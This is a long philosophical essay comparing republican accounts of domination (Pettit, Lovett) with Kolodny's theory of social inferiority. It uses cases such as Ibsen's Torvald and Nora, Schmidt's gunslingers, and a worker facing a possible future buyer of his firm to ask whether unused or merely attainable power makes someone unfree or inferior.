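The two views often recommend the same policies. Kramer, quoted by Carter and Shnayderman, argues that the best way to make oppression unlikely is usually to stop people accumulating the power to oppress. *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?* (Carter 2008) suggests that republicans and liberals might reach equivalent judgements about freedom either because they are describing the same thing in different words or because they are describing different things that usually occur together. If they are describing different things, we cannot tell from their agreement about policy which one makes people unfree.

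### Does the republican view find domination everywhere?

Caring for others raises a problem for the republican theory of domination. Marilyn Friedman points out that a carer could throw a helpless patient down the stairs instead of helping him up them. If this ability is enough for domination, every carer dominates her patients, and the theory makes care itself look suspicious. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettit accepts that both caring and uncaring parents dominate their children in a state of nature.

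Most carers do not live in a state of nature, however, and republicans can ask what a carer is able to do without risking punishment. Under a law against assault, she cannot push a patient down the stairs at will, because she might lose her job and go to prison. In this sense the law removes her power, even though she is still physically able to push the patient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar account of how laws against domestic violence reduce domination at home.

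Republicans need to appeal to punishment to avoid an objection that Carter and Shnayderman raise against a related theory. Christian List and Laura Valentini define freedom as the robust absence of any constraint, whether or not anyone controls the person who could impose it. Carter and Shnayderman describe a man called Mark, whose wife could easily stab him with a kitchen knife while he naps. They argue that List and Valentini's definition makes Mark as unfree as a slave. List and Valentini consider only "nearby" possibilities, meaning those that require little to be different, but this doesn't avoid the objection because only the wife's mind would have to change. Republicans can reply that the wife, unlike the slave's master, would face punishment.

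The reply depends on what it means to be able to act with impunity. Carter and Shnayderman think neither obvious definition works. If people have impunity only when they face no possibility of punishment, a one-in-a-million chance of prison would end a carer's domination of her patient. If people have impunity whenever they escape punishment, everyone might have it, because any crime might go unpunished.

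The best answer is that impunity comes in degrees. A nurse on a busy ward with regular inspections has very little. A carer who lives alone with a patient who cannot speak may have a great deal, although the same law applies to her. It seems right that she has a worrying kind of power over him, even if she is devoted to him, and that inspections would reduce it. On the republican view, then, some caring relationships involve domination, but not all of them do.

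Republicans must still decide how much protection is enough. Prison deters most people but not an attacker who does not care what happens to him, and no society can protect its members against everything that anyone might want to do. Lovett and Pettit accept that total protection is impossible and use the eyeball test to decide when people have enough. But it is hard to judge whether someone has good reason to be afraid without asking how likely an attack is. Republicans can ask how well she would be protected against a hostile neighbour while ignoring how likely this particular neighbour is to be hostile. But they also have to decide which kinds of hostility she needs protection against, and probability seems relevant to that. Carter and Shnayderman suspect that defining freedom by the eyeball test would lead to difficulties much like List and Valentini's.

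Critics also argue that nobody could be free on the republican view, because someone might always acquire the means to take over the state. This objection is weaker, because someone who might acquire those means has only attainable power, which Pettit does not count as domination. Groups that could act together without acquiring anything new are a harder case.

Ian Shapiro objects that republican theorists find domination in the wrong places. He imagines a playground bully who could beat up any of the smaller children but, as everyone knows, beats up only the black ones. He also points out that Senator Joseph McCarthy had the same power to interfere in the lives of Americans on the right and on the left in the 1950s, but that people on the left had far more reason to fear him. If domination is the ability to interfere at will, the bully dominates the white children as much as the black ones,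 and McCarthy dominated people on the right as much as those on the left.

The probability view can account for this case, because the bully is much more likely to attack the black children. Carter and Shnayderman make a similar point about the Patriot Act, which gave the US government wide powers over everyone in the country. List and Valentini's theory implies that the Act reduced everyone's freedom equally. On the probability view, the Act affected Musa, a devout Muslim student from Pakistan who was studying nuclear physics, far more than Joe, a white Christian who worked for an insurance company in rural South Dakota.

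Republicans can reply that domination is not the only thing that can be wrong with a playground. The black children suffer beatings, fear of more beatings, and racism. The white children's lesser complaint is that they are safe only as long as the bully's prejudices do not change. This reply works best if the white children have some reason to be careful, for instance because the bully might turn on anyone who defended his victims. If he would never hurt them whatever they did, they are in the same position as the giant's neighbours, and it is much less plausible that he dominates them.

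### Should only exercised power count?

Eva Kittay supports Friedman's proposal to count only actual or attempted interference as domination. She holds that unequal power between a carer and a dependent person is not domination unless the carer abuses it. The proposal handles the devoted carer and the white children in the playground as easily as the giant. It also fits one common use of the word "domination". In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Columbus sails round the edges of the Americas without ever landing or harming anybody. We would hardly call this European domination, even though Europeans would still have had the power to do what they actually did.

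Friedman might accept that the kind master dominates nobody if that makes the theory more manageable. A more serious difficulty, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Victoria Costa, concerns women who escape interference through seduction, ingratiation or avoidance. A wife might live in a country where the courts ignore domestic violence. She knows what happens in other marriages, so she agrees with her husband, hides her opinions and stays out of the way when he has been drinking. He never hits or threatens her, because she never gives him occasion to. If domination requires actual or attempted interference, he does not dominate her, and the better she becomes at placating him, the less likely it is that he ever will.

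A defender of Friedman might say that the husband's bad moods are a kind of threat. Some may be, but his wife may be judging entirely from what other husbands do. Thomas Wartenberg's work suggests a compromise in which past uses of power can affect a relationship long after they have ended. A worker whose boss has never threatened him may still do whatever he is told because he has seen the boss dismiss other people. In that case, domination requires that someone has used power, but not necessarily against the person dominated. Philosophers have paid little attention to how recent that use must be. The compromise also has the odd implication that a new boss with the same powers would dominate nobody until he dismissed his first worker, even if the whole staff already feared him.

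The wife's case is less of a problem for Carter and Kramer. If her husband would probably hit her for disagreeing with him, she probably can't both speak her mind and live safely at home, so she is less free. Her case therefore shows that some unused power matters, but not that it matters however unlikely its use is. To support that stronger claim, republicans need the case of a husband who could beat his wife with impunity but almost certainly never would, even if she defied him every day. Lovett and Pettit would say that he still dominates her. Carter and Kramer would say that he hardly affects her freedom, and Kolodny would ask instead whether his power makes her his inferior.

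## Can unused power make one person another's inferior?

Kolodny thinks unused power can make one person another's inferior, but only if it affects how the two regard or treat each other. One example is a husband who could beat his wife with impunity but almost certainly never would. If he enjoys having that power, or if she fears it, she is his inferior even if he never uses it. If he wishes he did not have it and she never thinks about it, it may not make her his inferior.

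### Why inferiority might be a separate complaint

*The Pecking Order* argues largely by elimination. According to Wilson, Kolodny begins with two familiar kinds of claim that people have on one another. Claims to improvement are claims to have one's situation made better, for instance with material goods or physical safety. Claims against invasion are claims that other people keep off one's body and perhaps one's property. Kolodny then argues that these two kinds of claim cannot explain a series of common political beliefs, but that a claim against being set beneath another person can.

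Kolodny's main example is the state. A state could give everyone all the help they are owed and use force only to defend people's rights. Nobody there would have a complaint about improvement or invasion, but many people still think such a state would have to justify its hold over them. He explains this by saying that the state places some people above the rest.

Republicans can reply that this argument by elimination leaves out an alternative, which is that the citizens of this state are exposed to a power they do not control. Kolodny thinks this complaint is an unstable mixture of a worry about invasion and a worry about hierarchy. He also claims that in ordinary language "mastery" and "servitude" mean subordination to another person, not just exposure to another will. Pettit answers that a master is someone with a certain power over others, and that people in servitude will mind their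 vulnerability to that power more than their lower rank.

Slavery and caste cannot settle whether unused power makes one person another's inferior, because their wrongness is "heavily overdetermined" (Jake Zuehl's phrase, quoted by Pettit). We need cases in which someone has power over others but does not outrank them, or in which people are exposed to one another's power as equals.

### Power, comparison and regard

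On Kolodny's account, inferiority can come from three kinds of inequality. The most obvious is being under another person's power or authority. He uses "authority" to mean power that rests on people's habits and has become routine between them, whether or not it is legitimate. A foreman has authority in this sense if his crew start work when he tells them to, without thinking about what would happen if they refused.

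People can also be inferior because they have less power over third parties than somebody else has, as members of a low caste do.

The remaining kind is unmerited regard. If a village respects its best doctor more than its worst, the difference may be deserved and make nobody inferior. Kolodny describes a difference in regard that is undeserved and involves no difference in power. In his example, the announced punishments for assaulting white people are harsher and more condemnatory than those for assaulting black people, but both deter attackers equally well. White people are no safer, but Kolodny thinks black people have a complaint, because the law treats attacks on them as less serious. This complaint would be hard to express as one about anybody's unchecked power to interfere.

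These inequalities create inferiority only within a real relationship between individual human beings. As Icardi explains, the two people must either interact or belong to the same society. A hermit is no one's inferior, however many strong people live elsewhere. It must also be possible to say which person stands higher, so if a bank can evict a family, the family's superiors are the people who make the bank's decisions, not the bank itself. Kolodny says the same about the state, which, in a phrase Pettit quotes, "is, when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people".

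### Exercising, endorsing and submitting

In passages that Pettit quotes from the book, Kolodny gives three ways in which greater power can make someone a superior. Any one of them is enough, but greater power by itself is not.

The stronger person may exercise the power, as when a husband forbids his wife to take a job.

The stronger person may instead endorse his power. Kolodny says he does so if he welcomes it, exploits it by accepting gifts meant to placate him, wants the other person to submit to it, or wants third parties to think more highly of him because of it. A husband who has never forbidden anything, but likes to remind his friends that he could, endorses his power.

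Finally, the weaker person may submit. She does this if the stronger person's power makes her fearful, anxious or concerned that he will use it badly, or grateful that he uses it well or not at all. She also submits if her actions express such feelings, even insincerely. For example, a wife submits if she hides her opinions and stays out of her husband's way when he has been drinking. A wife who thanks her husband for letting her see her friends is submitting too, because she is treating as a favour something she should be able to take for granted.

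Power can therefore subordinate someone without being used, if the stronger person welcomes it or the weaker person fears it. The table compares Kolodny's conclusions with republican ones. It assumes that nothing makes the inequality less objectionable, and it leaves aside comparative power and regard.

| | **Kolodny: is she his inferior?** | **Republicans: does he dominate her?** |
|---|---|---|
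| **He forbids her to work** | Yes, because he exercises his power | Yes |
| **He forbids nothing but enjoys being able to** | Yes, because he endorses it | Yes |
| **He regrets his power but she fears it** | Yes, because she submits | Yes |
| **He regrets his power and she is grateful that he doesn't use it** | Yes, because she submits | Yes |
| **He regrets his power and she is neither fearful nor grateful** | No | Yes |
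| **He has no power, but both think he does and she obeys out of fear** | Yes, because she submits to power she believes he has | Arguably, because her belief gives him power |

Something like the last case occurs in Gogol's play *The Government Inspector*. The officials of a small town mistake a penniless clerk for a powerful inspector and press money on him. Kolodny holds that "real or believed greater power" is enough for inferiority, so on his view the clerk is their superior until they discover the mistake. Pettit, citing Hobbes's remark that reputation of power is power, would say that the clerk really has power while the mistake lasts. That seems right, since he only has to ask for a loan to get one.

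The case of a man who secretly enjoys his power over his wife is less clear. Pettit assumes that the weaker person must notice the endorsement, although the list he quotes from Kolodny does not require this. The assumption makes Kolodny's view more plausible, because rank is social, and a pleasure that never shows in anything the man says or does seems too little to place his wife beneath him. But it also means that a husband can avoid subordinating his wife by hiding his pleasure well enough, which republicans will think is too easy.

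### What makes greater power less objectionable

Kolodny uses the term "tempering factors" for whatever makes an inequality less objectionable. One such factor is brevity, especially when the inequality arises by chance. Another is that the power is limited to one setting, as when flight attendants can tell passengers to sit down, but only on the plane. The content of the power may also be limited, so that a teacher can set a pupil an essay but cannot tell him whom to marry. Inequality also matters less if the weaker person can easily leave, or if the two people are equals in some other recognised relationship, as an employer and a worker are when each has one vote.

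These factors help explain why Pettit and Kolodny would describe a mugging differently. In Pettit's view, a mugger can dominate someone who generally has far more power, because for a few minutes the mugger can interfere at will. In Kolodny's view, the encounter is too brief and accidental to make the mugger an objectionable superior. Kolodny seems right about the mugger's rank, but the victim still has an equally serious complaint about violence, which Kolodny would put under claims against invasion.

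Kolodny treats bondage and caste as the clearest cases of untempered inequality. Nineteenth-century marriage was nearly as untempered, because it usually lasted for life, the husband controlled money, work and children, and the wife could seldom afford to leave. Spouses who each earn a living and could easily divorce may still be unequal in some ways, but their inequality is much less objectionable.

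The state's power is also largely untempered. Kolodny accepts that it reaches into most of life, has few limits and is almost impossible to escape except by moving to another state. He therefore proposes further conditions that could stop officials from being other people's superiors. There must be impersonal reasons for giving officials greater power, and they must use it only to serve those reasons. What they do must apply to themselves as well as to others. Citizens must have equal opportunities to influence how officials use their power, and officials must answer to citizens without citizens having to answer to them in the same way. If all these conditions hold, a judge who sends a thief to prison exercises great power over him, but not as his superior.

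Tempering differs from refusing to exercise or endorse power. An employer who dismisses a worker exercises her power over him even if he could get many other jobs. Those jobs may make his inferiority unobjectionable, but she has still used her power.

### Do republicans object to mere possibilities?

Kolodny calls republicans "possibilists" to contrast them with people who object to inferiority, who he thinks care only about what actually happens. Pettit replies that having a power is itself a fact about the actual world.

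Kolodny's account of tempering makes the charge harder to sustain. A worker who could easily find another job is less objectionably inferior, even if he never looks for one. A teacher's power is less objectionable if she could not give her pupils orders at weekends, whether or not she wants to. Both factors concern what people could do, not what they do. Kolodny also says having power over someone involves what one can do to them as well as what one does.

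Both sides care about abilities, but they disagree about whether an ability is enough for a serious complaint, or whether someone must also exercise it, endorse it or submit to it. Kolodny's strongest cases are those in which an ability makes no difference to anyone's life. The claim that the gentle giant subordinates people who never think about him is much easier to doubt than the claim that an employer subordinates workers who watch what they say.

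### Could Torvald end Nora's inferiority by himself?

Pettit objects that Kolodny gives people's attitudes too large a role. His example is Torvald and Nora, the married couple in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. The law and customs of the time give Torvald power over his wife. Pettit argues that if Nora's problem were subordination, Torvald could solve it by being entirely well meaning, and perhaps regretting his power. But he would still have that power and could change his mind the next day.

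Ibsen's Torvald is very unlike the man Pettit describes. He forbids Nora to eat macaroons, and when he forgives her for a forgery, he tells her that forgiveness makes a wife doubly her husband's own. John Stuart Mill fits Pettit's description better. Before he married in 1851, Mill wrote a formal protest against the legal powers he was about to acquire over his wife and promised never to use them.

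Even a husband like Mill could not be sure of ending his wife's inferiority by himself. If exercising power, endorsing it and submitting to it are each enough for subordination, then subordination ends only when nobody does any of them. Pettit writes that either party can end it, the husband by refusing to exercise or endorse his power, or the wife by refusing to submit. But if Torvald gives up every wish to control Nora and she is still afraid of him, she is submitting, and if she defies him and he punishes her, he is exercising his power.

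Kolodny also defines submission broadly enough to include mere "concern" that the stronger person may use the power badly. A sensible woman whose husband could legally take her earnings and her children might be concerned even if he was kind, and a promise like Mill's had no legal force. If her concern counts as submission, Kolodny will agree with republicans that most wives under such laws have a serious complaint.

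This answer brings him closer to the republicans he criticises, because she is concerned about something that may never happen. He can say that her concern is real and affects how she lives now, even if the harm never comes. But it is odd to say that the inequality depends on her concern, since the inequality makes her concern reasonable.

Torvald's goodwill also leaves other kinds of inferiority in place. A wife in the play cannot borrow money without her husband's consent, so Nora has to borrow in secret. Torvald can borrow, sign contracts and run a bank. Pettit thinks that people can undo inequalities of comparative power and status by changing their attitudes, just as they can undo power over someone, but this is hard to believe about Torvald. To avoid exercising his greater power over third parties, he would have to give up much of his ordinary business, and he could not make lenders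 and shopkeepers treat Nora as his equal just by wishing it.

To remove these complications, suppose that Torvald never uses his power and hates having it. Nora trusts him so completely that she feels neither concern nor gratitude, and nobody else treats her as his inferior. Kolodny has to say that she is not his inferior. Republicans say that he still dominates her, and that she can reasonably object to a law that makes her freedom depend on the kind of man she married.

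Pettit's objection partly succeeds. It shows that avoiding subordination does not answer every complaint about the marriage law, but not that Kolodny has misdescribed subordination, which Pettit treats as a separate complaint from domination. Other egalitarians can go further than Kolodny. On Ingham's view, unequal power that everyone knows about can lower Nora's status regardless of how she and Torvald feel about it.

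Wilson suggests another reason why Nora might want more than Torvald's goodwill. Because people are vulnerable and their relationships last, they need confidence in how others will treat them in future. Torvald's past kindness gives Nora some confidence, but she would have better grounds for it if the law stopped him from controlling her.

### Does the law matter less if the problem is subordination?

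Pettit concludes from Torvald's case that people who care only about subordination have a much weaker case for legal reform than people who care about domination. He argues that good laws can remove domination just by existing, as antibodies make someone immune to a disease whether or not the person knows about them. But he thinks laws are neither necessary nor sufficient for ending subordination, because people could end it through their attitudes without any law, and might continue to think and feel in hierarchical ways after the law had changed.

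This makes little practical difference to marriage. A government cannot make every husband regret his power, but it can take the power away. Pettit accepts that the law could help enormously to reduce subordination. If Nora is concerned about her husband's legal powers, abolishing them is the most direct remedy.

The objection is stronger in the case of rulers, who cannot simply refuse to exercise their power. Kolodny says that rulers do not subordinate citizens if they meet his further conditions, and Pettit points out that officials might meet these conditions just by choosing to restrain themselves. He quotes Kolodny as saying that equal influence "can rest on the disposition of people" to use their greater power in ways that respect it. A well-meaning ruler might then stop being anyone's superior without losing any of his powers.

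Against this, Wilson reports that Kolodny also thinks the people must control their highest officials. The people must be able to decide who holds office, constrain or overrule decisions, and give directives that officials follow. A despot who merely chose to govern well would not give them these abilities. But Kolodny leaves open whether citizens always need equal influence, since treating them with equal consideration might be enough. To the extent that he allows this, Pettit's worry about well-meaning rulers remains.

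### Would the weaker person be to blame?

Pettit also argues that if people can end subordination by changing their attitudes, they have a moral reason to do so. The strong should then avoid exercising or endorsing their power and, more surprisingly, the weak should cultivate indifference or defiance. If the weak fail to banish their submissive attitudes, they "can only blame themselves", which would be cruel to say to a frightened wife.

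The objection's conclusion does not follow from Kolodny's account. A wife cannot end her subordination by defiance while her husband is still exercising or endorsing his power, so the objection applies only when he has stopped doing both and only her own feelings keep her beneath him. Even then, people cannot always choose to stop being afraid. If her fear is reasonable, she has done nothing wrong by feeling it. And a woman who pretends to be grateful to avoid a beating may be taking her best option.

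A claim against inferiority is also a claim on other people. Icardi describes it as a request that they not make you their inferior or anyone else's. Having such a claim doesn't automatically give you a duty to protect yourself. You have a claim on other people not to steal your bicycle, and if you forget to lock it, the thief is still the one who wrongs you.

Pettit contrasts this supposed search for culprits with the republican approach. In his view, people can complain to the state about domination and ask it to change the law without anyone being to blame. But Kolodny can also direct complaints to the state. Pettit himself quotes him as saying that people have claims on the state to prevent or undo untempered inequalities of power, authority and regard. The worker can ask for a law against unfair dismissal without accusing his employer of anything or blaming himself for being afraid.

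Weaker people's behaviour can still help to sustain a hierarchy. If everyone in a village steps off the path when the squire walks by, their deference is part of what gives him his rank, and they might weaken it if they all refused at once. We can admire the first villager to refuse, and encourage others to join her, without blaming those who have families to feed and a landlord to please.

### Are equally matched gunslingers anyone's inferiors?

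If equal people can dominate one another, domination must be different from inferiority. Andreas Schmidt's example of equally fast gunslingers, which the philosopher MacRae revisits in *Does domination require unequal power?*, is meant to show that equals can dominate one another. The gunslingers live in a Wild West where everyone is a deadly shot and nobody avenges or prosecutes a killing.

The gunslingers' equal power does not keep them in check, because a victim is dead before he can retaliate and nobody else will do it for him. Each gunslinger therefore has unchecked power over everyone else, though none of them has more power than another.

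On Kolodny's account, when people are all equally powerful, nobody's power makes anyone else inferior. They can still complain that they lack physical safety, which Kolodny counts among claims to improvement, and anyone who gets shot has a claim against invasion.

MacRae argues that if we call this domination, we will have to give up much of what theorists usually say about it:

- We can no longer say that domination as such involves mastery, servitude or a denial of equal status, because none of the gunslingers is anybody's master.
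- Domination no longer seems to identify what is distinctively wrong in the standard cases, such as the kindly master and the benevolent despot. Part of what connects these cases is that one person stands above another.
- It becomes harder to say that domination is always objectionable, because people can have unchecked power over one another in situations where the complaint would seem strange.

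MacRae thinks republicans could accept Schmidt's view, but only by changing their idea of domination much more than they have realised. He does not claim that the view is incoherent.

His point about mastery and servitude is convincing. He also thinks we could no longer describe domination as an inability to look others in the eye, but this does not follow on Pettit's version of the eyeball test. The gunslingers have good reason to fear one another, so they fail that test even though they are equals.

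Two friends climbing a remote mountain could each cut the other's rope at some point and pass it off as an accident, yet it would seem odd for either to complain that the other dominates him. This doesn't show that their equal power is the reason, since they also chose to climb together and will be home by evening. If a government forced two strangers to live with such power over each other for years, both would have a serious complaint, though perhaps mainly against the government.

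We can test exposure and standing separately by changing Schmidt's case. Suppose the town has ten residents, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of shooting any given neighbour in a year. Each resident then faces a total risk of about 0.9 per cent a year. Now suppose one resident becomes sheriff and confiscates everyone else's guns. He has a 0.9 per cent chance of shooting any given resident in a year, so the other nine are in about as much danger as before.

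In the original town, each of the ten people had the power to kill the other nine, making 90 such powers in total. Now there are only nine, all held by the sheriff. This would be a great improvement if exposure to unchecked power were all that mattered, because each unarmed resident is now at the mercy of one person instead of nine. But it would be a clear loss if only standing mattered, because the ten used to be equals and now nine of them have reason to avoid angering the sheriff.

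The loss of standing seems real. The unarmed residents now have to please a man who has no comparable reason to please them, and if they are afraid of him, they are his inferiors on Kolodny's account even if he never shoots anyone. But it would be hard to deny that they also had a complaint before, when any of nine people could have killed them without being punished.

Republicans can recognise both complaints if, like Pettit, they ask for security that is adequate and equal. The original gunslingers are equally secure, but none is adequately secure. After the confiscation, the sheriff is safe from being shot, while the other nine are still not adequately secure and are no longer as secure as he is.

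## Does a person who could become rich already have power over others?

A person who could become rich usually does not already have power over others. Ann might one day make a fortune and buy the firm that employs a worker, but she cannot dismiss him until she owns it. Her prospects may still give him reason to worry, and in some circumstances they can give her a lesser power over him before she has any money.

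### How wealth gives people power

In *Wealth, Power, and Equality*, Adam Lovett (2025; not the republican theorist Frank Lovett) argues that rich people have power over others because they can pay them to do things. Some theorists define power over people as the ability to affect what they do, and others as the ability to affect how well their lives go. A rich person can do both by offering someone a salary. Adam Lovett concludes that every inequality of wealth gives the richer person some objectionable power over the poorer one, and that only complete equality of wealth would fully solve the problem.

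Republicans need not go so far. If a rich Ann offered the worker £1,000 to keep quiet at election time, she would be adding an option and leaving his others unchanged, which is not interference in Pettit's sense. Adam Lovett thinks the power to improve someone's life can be just as subordinating as the power to make it worse. In his example, a doctor makes the only cure for a patient's fatal illness and will supply it only if the patient becomes his servant. Withholding the cure would leave the patient no worse off than if the doctor had never made it, but the doctor clearly has great power over him. Pettit has a related worry, and supports welfare laws partly because without them others could exploit people's poverty to get them to accept contracts under which they are likely to be dominated.

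On Adam Lovett's account, the doctor has this power "once the doctor has the cure in hand". A chemist who might discover a cure next year cannot yet demand anything for it. Similarly, Lovett defines wealth as the control of resources that someone actually has. So even a philosopher who thinks that all unequal wealth subordinates people has no reason to say that Ann's future wealth already does so.

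Paying people is also an expensive way to control them. With £1 million, Ann could offer a thousand people £1,000 each, but not £1 million each. If she owned the firm, though, she could make a hundred employees watch what they say without paying them anything extra.

Rich people can also gain power through the state. In *Wealth and Power*, Bennett, Brouwer and Claassen (2023) distinguish this from the power that people exercise directly in the economy. Companies and rich individuals lobby officials and donate to campaigns. They can also influence governments without trying to, because governments fear that investors will take their money elsewhere.

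It is hard to measure how much influence money buys. According to Bennett and colleagues, researchers have struggled to show that campaign donations in the United States win elections or change how legislators behave, although politicians act as if donations were crucial. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page instead compared policy outcomes with public opinion on 1,779 questions. A change happened about 18 per cent of the time when fewer than one in five people at the 90th percentile of income supported it, and 45 per cent of the time when four in five did. The preferences of people on median incomes had no statistically significant effect. These figures suggest that richer Americans get their way more often, but they don't show how, and some of the difference could be what Barry called luck.

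### What is possible for Ann?

In Pettit's terms, dismissing the worker is "possible for" the employer, who could do it just by deciding to. Ann does not yet have the resources, so there is only a "possibility that" she will gain this power.

These labels can be confusing, because in ordinary English it is also possible for Ann to dismiss the worker. She could make a fortune, buy the firm and then dismiss him. But the employer is already able to dismiss him, whereas Ann only might become able to, just as a beginner might become able to speak Russian.

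Pettit recognises two grounds for concern: a probability-based one, that a person may suffer interference, and a power-based one, that he is already under someone's power. The worker has both grounds for concern about his employer, but only the probability-based one about Ann.

### Two workers with the same risk

To isolate the difference, suppose two workers in different towns face the same risk of losing their jobs for talking about politics. Peter's employer can dismiss him today, and there is a 2 per cent chance that she will do so within ten years. Joe's employer has signed a binding guarantee that she will not dismiss him for what he says, but the guarantee ends if she sells the firm. Ann has a 10 per cent chance of buying the firm within ten years. If Ann buys it, there is a 20 per cent chance that she will dismiss Joe within that time. His risk is therefore also 2 per cent (10% ×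 20%).

| Over the next ten years | **Peter and his employer** | **Joe and Ann** |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance that she has the power to dismiss him at some point** | 100% | 10% |
| **Chance that she dismisses him** | 2% | 2% |
| **Chance that he keeps his job because she never has the power** | 0% | 90% |
| **Chance that he keeps his job because she has the power but spares him** | 98% | 8% |
| **Expected time under her power** | About ten years | About six months |

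The last row assumes that if Ann buys the firm, she is equally likely to do so at any time in the ten years. She would then own it for five years on average, and 10 per cent of five years is six months.

On the probability view, the two workers have the same complaint. If dismissal would cost either of them £20,000, his expected loss is £400. Pettit can agree about the size of this risk, but he would say that Peter has another complaint. Peter's safety depends entirely on his employer's restraint, so he speaks at election time only because she allows it. Joe is safe mainly because Ann does not own the firm.

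The two concerns are easier to separate when the probabilities are very low. Suppose Peter's employer becomes so tolerant that the chance of her dismissing him falls to one in a million. He has almost nothing to fear, but she could still dismiss him this afternoon. By contrast, if Ann's chance of buying the firm fell to one in a million, Joe would have almost nothing to complain about.

Now suppose Ann still has a 10 per cent chance of buying the firm but would certainly never dismiss Joe. He would have no reason to fear for his job, but there would still be a 10 per cent chance that he would come to depend on her goodwill. Republicans should therefore say that Joe originally faced both a 2 per cent risk of dismissal and a 10 per cent risk of domination.

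Liberals such as Carter and Kramer will reply that only the 2 per cent matters to either man's freedom. The numbers don't show whether they are right, but the two workers can ask for different things. Peter can ask his employer to give up a power she has, for instance by signing a guarantee like Joe's. Ann has no such power, so Joe can instead ask her for a promise, or ask the present owner for a guarantee that would survive a sale.

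Ann's prospects could affect Joe now in one way. If she bought the firm in nine years, she could dismiss him for something he says this week. Suppose she announces that if she ever owns the firm, she will dismiss everyone who has spoken in favour of the government. If Joe believes her, he will think that speaking in its favour carries a 10 per cent risk of dismissal instead of 2 per cent. Ann has made a credible threat, which is interference in Pettit's sense, even though she owns nothing yet.

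So Ann may already have a small power over Joe, the power to raise his risk by eight percentage points by making a threat. It is much weaker than the power to dismiss him, and it depends on whether anyone would believe her, since she might have no reason to carry out the threat years later.

### What follows if prospects count as power?

A more general reason not to treat attainable power as power is that we would have to treat everybody's prospects the same way. Ann could become as rich as Peter's employer. If that gave her a rich person's power, she would already be the employer's equal, even with an empty bank account. Peter might become rich too, so he would already have as much power as his employer and would have no grounds to complain about being less powerful. On this view, a society where anybody with talent could rise to the top would have no hierarchy.

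It is very hard to believe that a person who could become rich already has power over others. Some Roman slaves gained their freedom, grew rich and bought slaves of their own, but they were not their masters' equals while they were still enslaved. If we counted the power people might gain, we would also have to count the power they might lose. A rich man whose business could fail would then already be less powerful, even while he could still buy whatever he liked.

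Ingham cites an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson that makes the same point about chance. In a fair lottery, everyone has an equal chance of becoming a plantation overseer, and the losers must work in gangs under the overseers' arbitrary rule. The losers had the same opportunity as the winners, but they are plainly not the winners' equals after the draw.

One possible reply is to discount attainable power by its probability, which would give Ann about a tenth of an owner's power. This avoids the conclusion that she already has as much power as an owner, but it still gives strange results.

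Suppose a hundred labourers draw lots every Monday, and the winner has complete power over the other 99 for a week. Over the next ten years, or 520 weeks, this week's winner can expect to rule for 6.19 weeks, which is the present week plus 1 per cent of the other 519. Each of the others can expect 5.19 weeks. If we add up present power and discounted future power, the labourers are nearly equal, even though one of them can order all the others about this week.

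Kolodny could say that this inequality is much less objectionable than a permanent one, because it is brief and arises by chance. That seems right, but it is less objectionable because power actually changes hands. If a single draw made the winner ruler for life, the losers' earlier chance of winning would do little to help them.

The argument so far is mainly about rank, so it bears most directly on theories like Kolodny's. Republicans such as Pettit don't think that domination requires unequal power, so they could accept that Peter and his employer dominate each other. But if prospects counted as power, republicans would have to say that almost everyone dominates almost everyone else, and that even slaves dominate their masters. They could then no longer explain what a free person has that a slave lacks.

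### Is a chance to gain influence a kind of influence?

Wolff, in *Equality and Hierarchy*, notes that philosophers often defend hierarchies of status with unequal rewards if everyone had a fair chance to reach the higher positions and the hierarchies serve a justified social purpose. Even if this defence gives us a reason to accept a hierarchy, the hierarchy still exists.

Viehoff (2019), in *Power and Equality*, defines political power as the opportunity to influence political decisions, so a citizen who could vote but stays at home has as much voting power as one who votes. But having this opportunity is different from having a chance to acquire it. If people can vote in November only if they register in October, an unregistered citizen has a chance in October to become able to vote. Viehoff says that this does not give him the power in October to influence the decision, and that if he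 fails to register he will lack that power in November too.

Whether an eligible citizen who has not registered has the power to vote seems to depend on how registration works. If the office must accept his form, he is rather like someone who has only to write a cheque, because nobody can stop him from registering and then voting. If a clerk may turn him away, as white officials in the American South often did to Black applicants, it is more natural to say that he lacks the power. Ann's position is more like this second case, because lenders, customers and the present owner could all refuse to deal with her.

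Viehoff leaves open whether someone who could have registered but didn't can complain about having no vote. Adam Lovett considers a more extreme case, in which people missed an early chance to stop a dictator through their own laziness or foolishness. He holds that the dictator still objectionably subordinates them once he is firmly in power. The same reasoning applies to Joe if he had a chance to buy the firm before Ann did. He may have no complaint that the sale was unfair, but she can still dismiss him, and he has reason to want protection from her.

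Kolodny also appeals to equal opportunity, but he applies it to influence over how officials use their power. In a passage Pettit quotes, he says that everyone subject to such power should have "as much opportunity as any other individual for informed, autonomous influence" over its use. For voting, he asks whether each person's vote has the same chance of being decisive if every pattern of other votes is equally likely. A permanent minority could meet this condition and still lose every vote, so the condition is fairly weak. But it still concerns what people can do with votes they already have, so someone who might gain a vote later does not meet it.

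Ingham argues that an equal chance of gaining office cannot explain why citizens in a democracy are equals. If an equal chance means that equally motivated people must have the same chance, even an ideal democracy fails, because charming and attractive candidates have an advantage. Choosing officials by lottery might do better. If it means only that people with similar talents and motivation must have similar chances, a country that chose its rulers by examination could do as well as a democracy, even though most of its citizens would have no say in what the rulers did.

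Ingham himself holds that social equality requires equal *arbitrary* power. He imagines a workers' cooperative in which only the manager can assign jobs. She must follow published criteria, and everyone knows she will lose her place in the cooperative if she doesn't. Nobody has any reason to flatter her, so she need not rank above the others. If Ann bought a firm but had to follow such rules, she could not punish Joe for his opinions.

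If Ann were rich, Viehoff would instead ask how her society justifies her advantages. A society may let doctors on duty park where other people can't, and expect drivers to make way for them. These privileges need not make doctors anyone's superiors if they are justified as serving everyone's equally important interests. The same privileges would make lords superior if people thought that lords mattered more. Adam Lovett objects that a benevolent dictator would subordinate people even if everyone accepted that his rule was good for them. The objection seems right about dictators, but a privilege as limited as a doctor's is much less troubling. Neither view gives us a reason to treat Ann as powerful before she has any advantages to justify.

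### An heir, a signature and a fortune on demand

People may respond to power they expect someone to gain before she has it, as adults do when they court the young heir to the throne in Ingham's example. Suppose a courtier thinks the boy has a 50 per cent chance of becoming king and is sure that, as king, he would give a post worth £20,000 to anyone who had been generous to him. If the courtier cares only about money, it is worth spending up to £10,000 on presents now.

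The boy therefore already has the power to get people to do things for him, but this is not the power of a king. If people heard that his uncle was about to seize the throne, they would stop giving the boy presents, even though nothing about him had changed.

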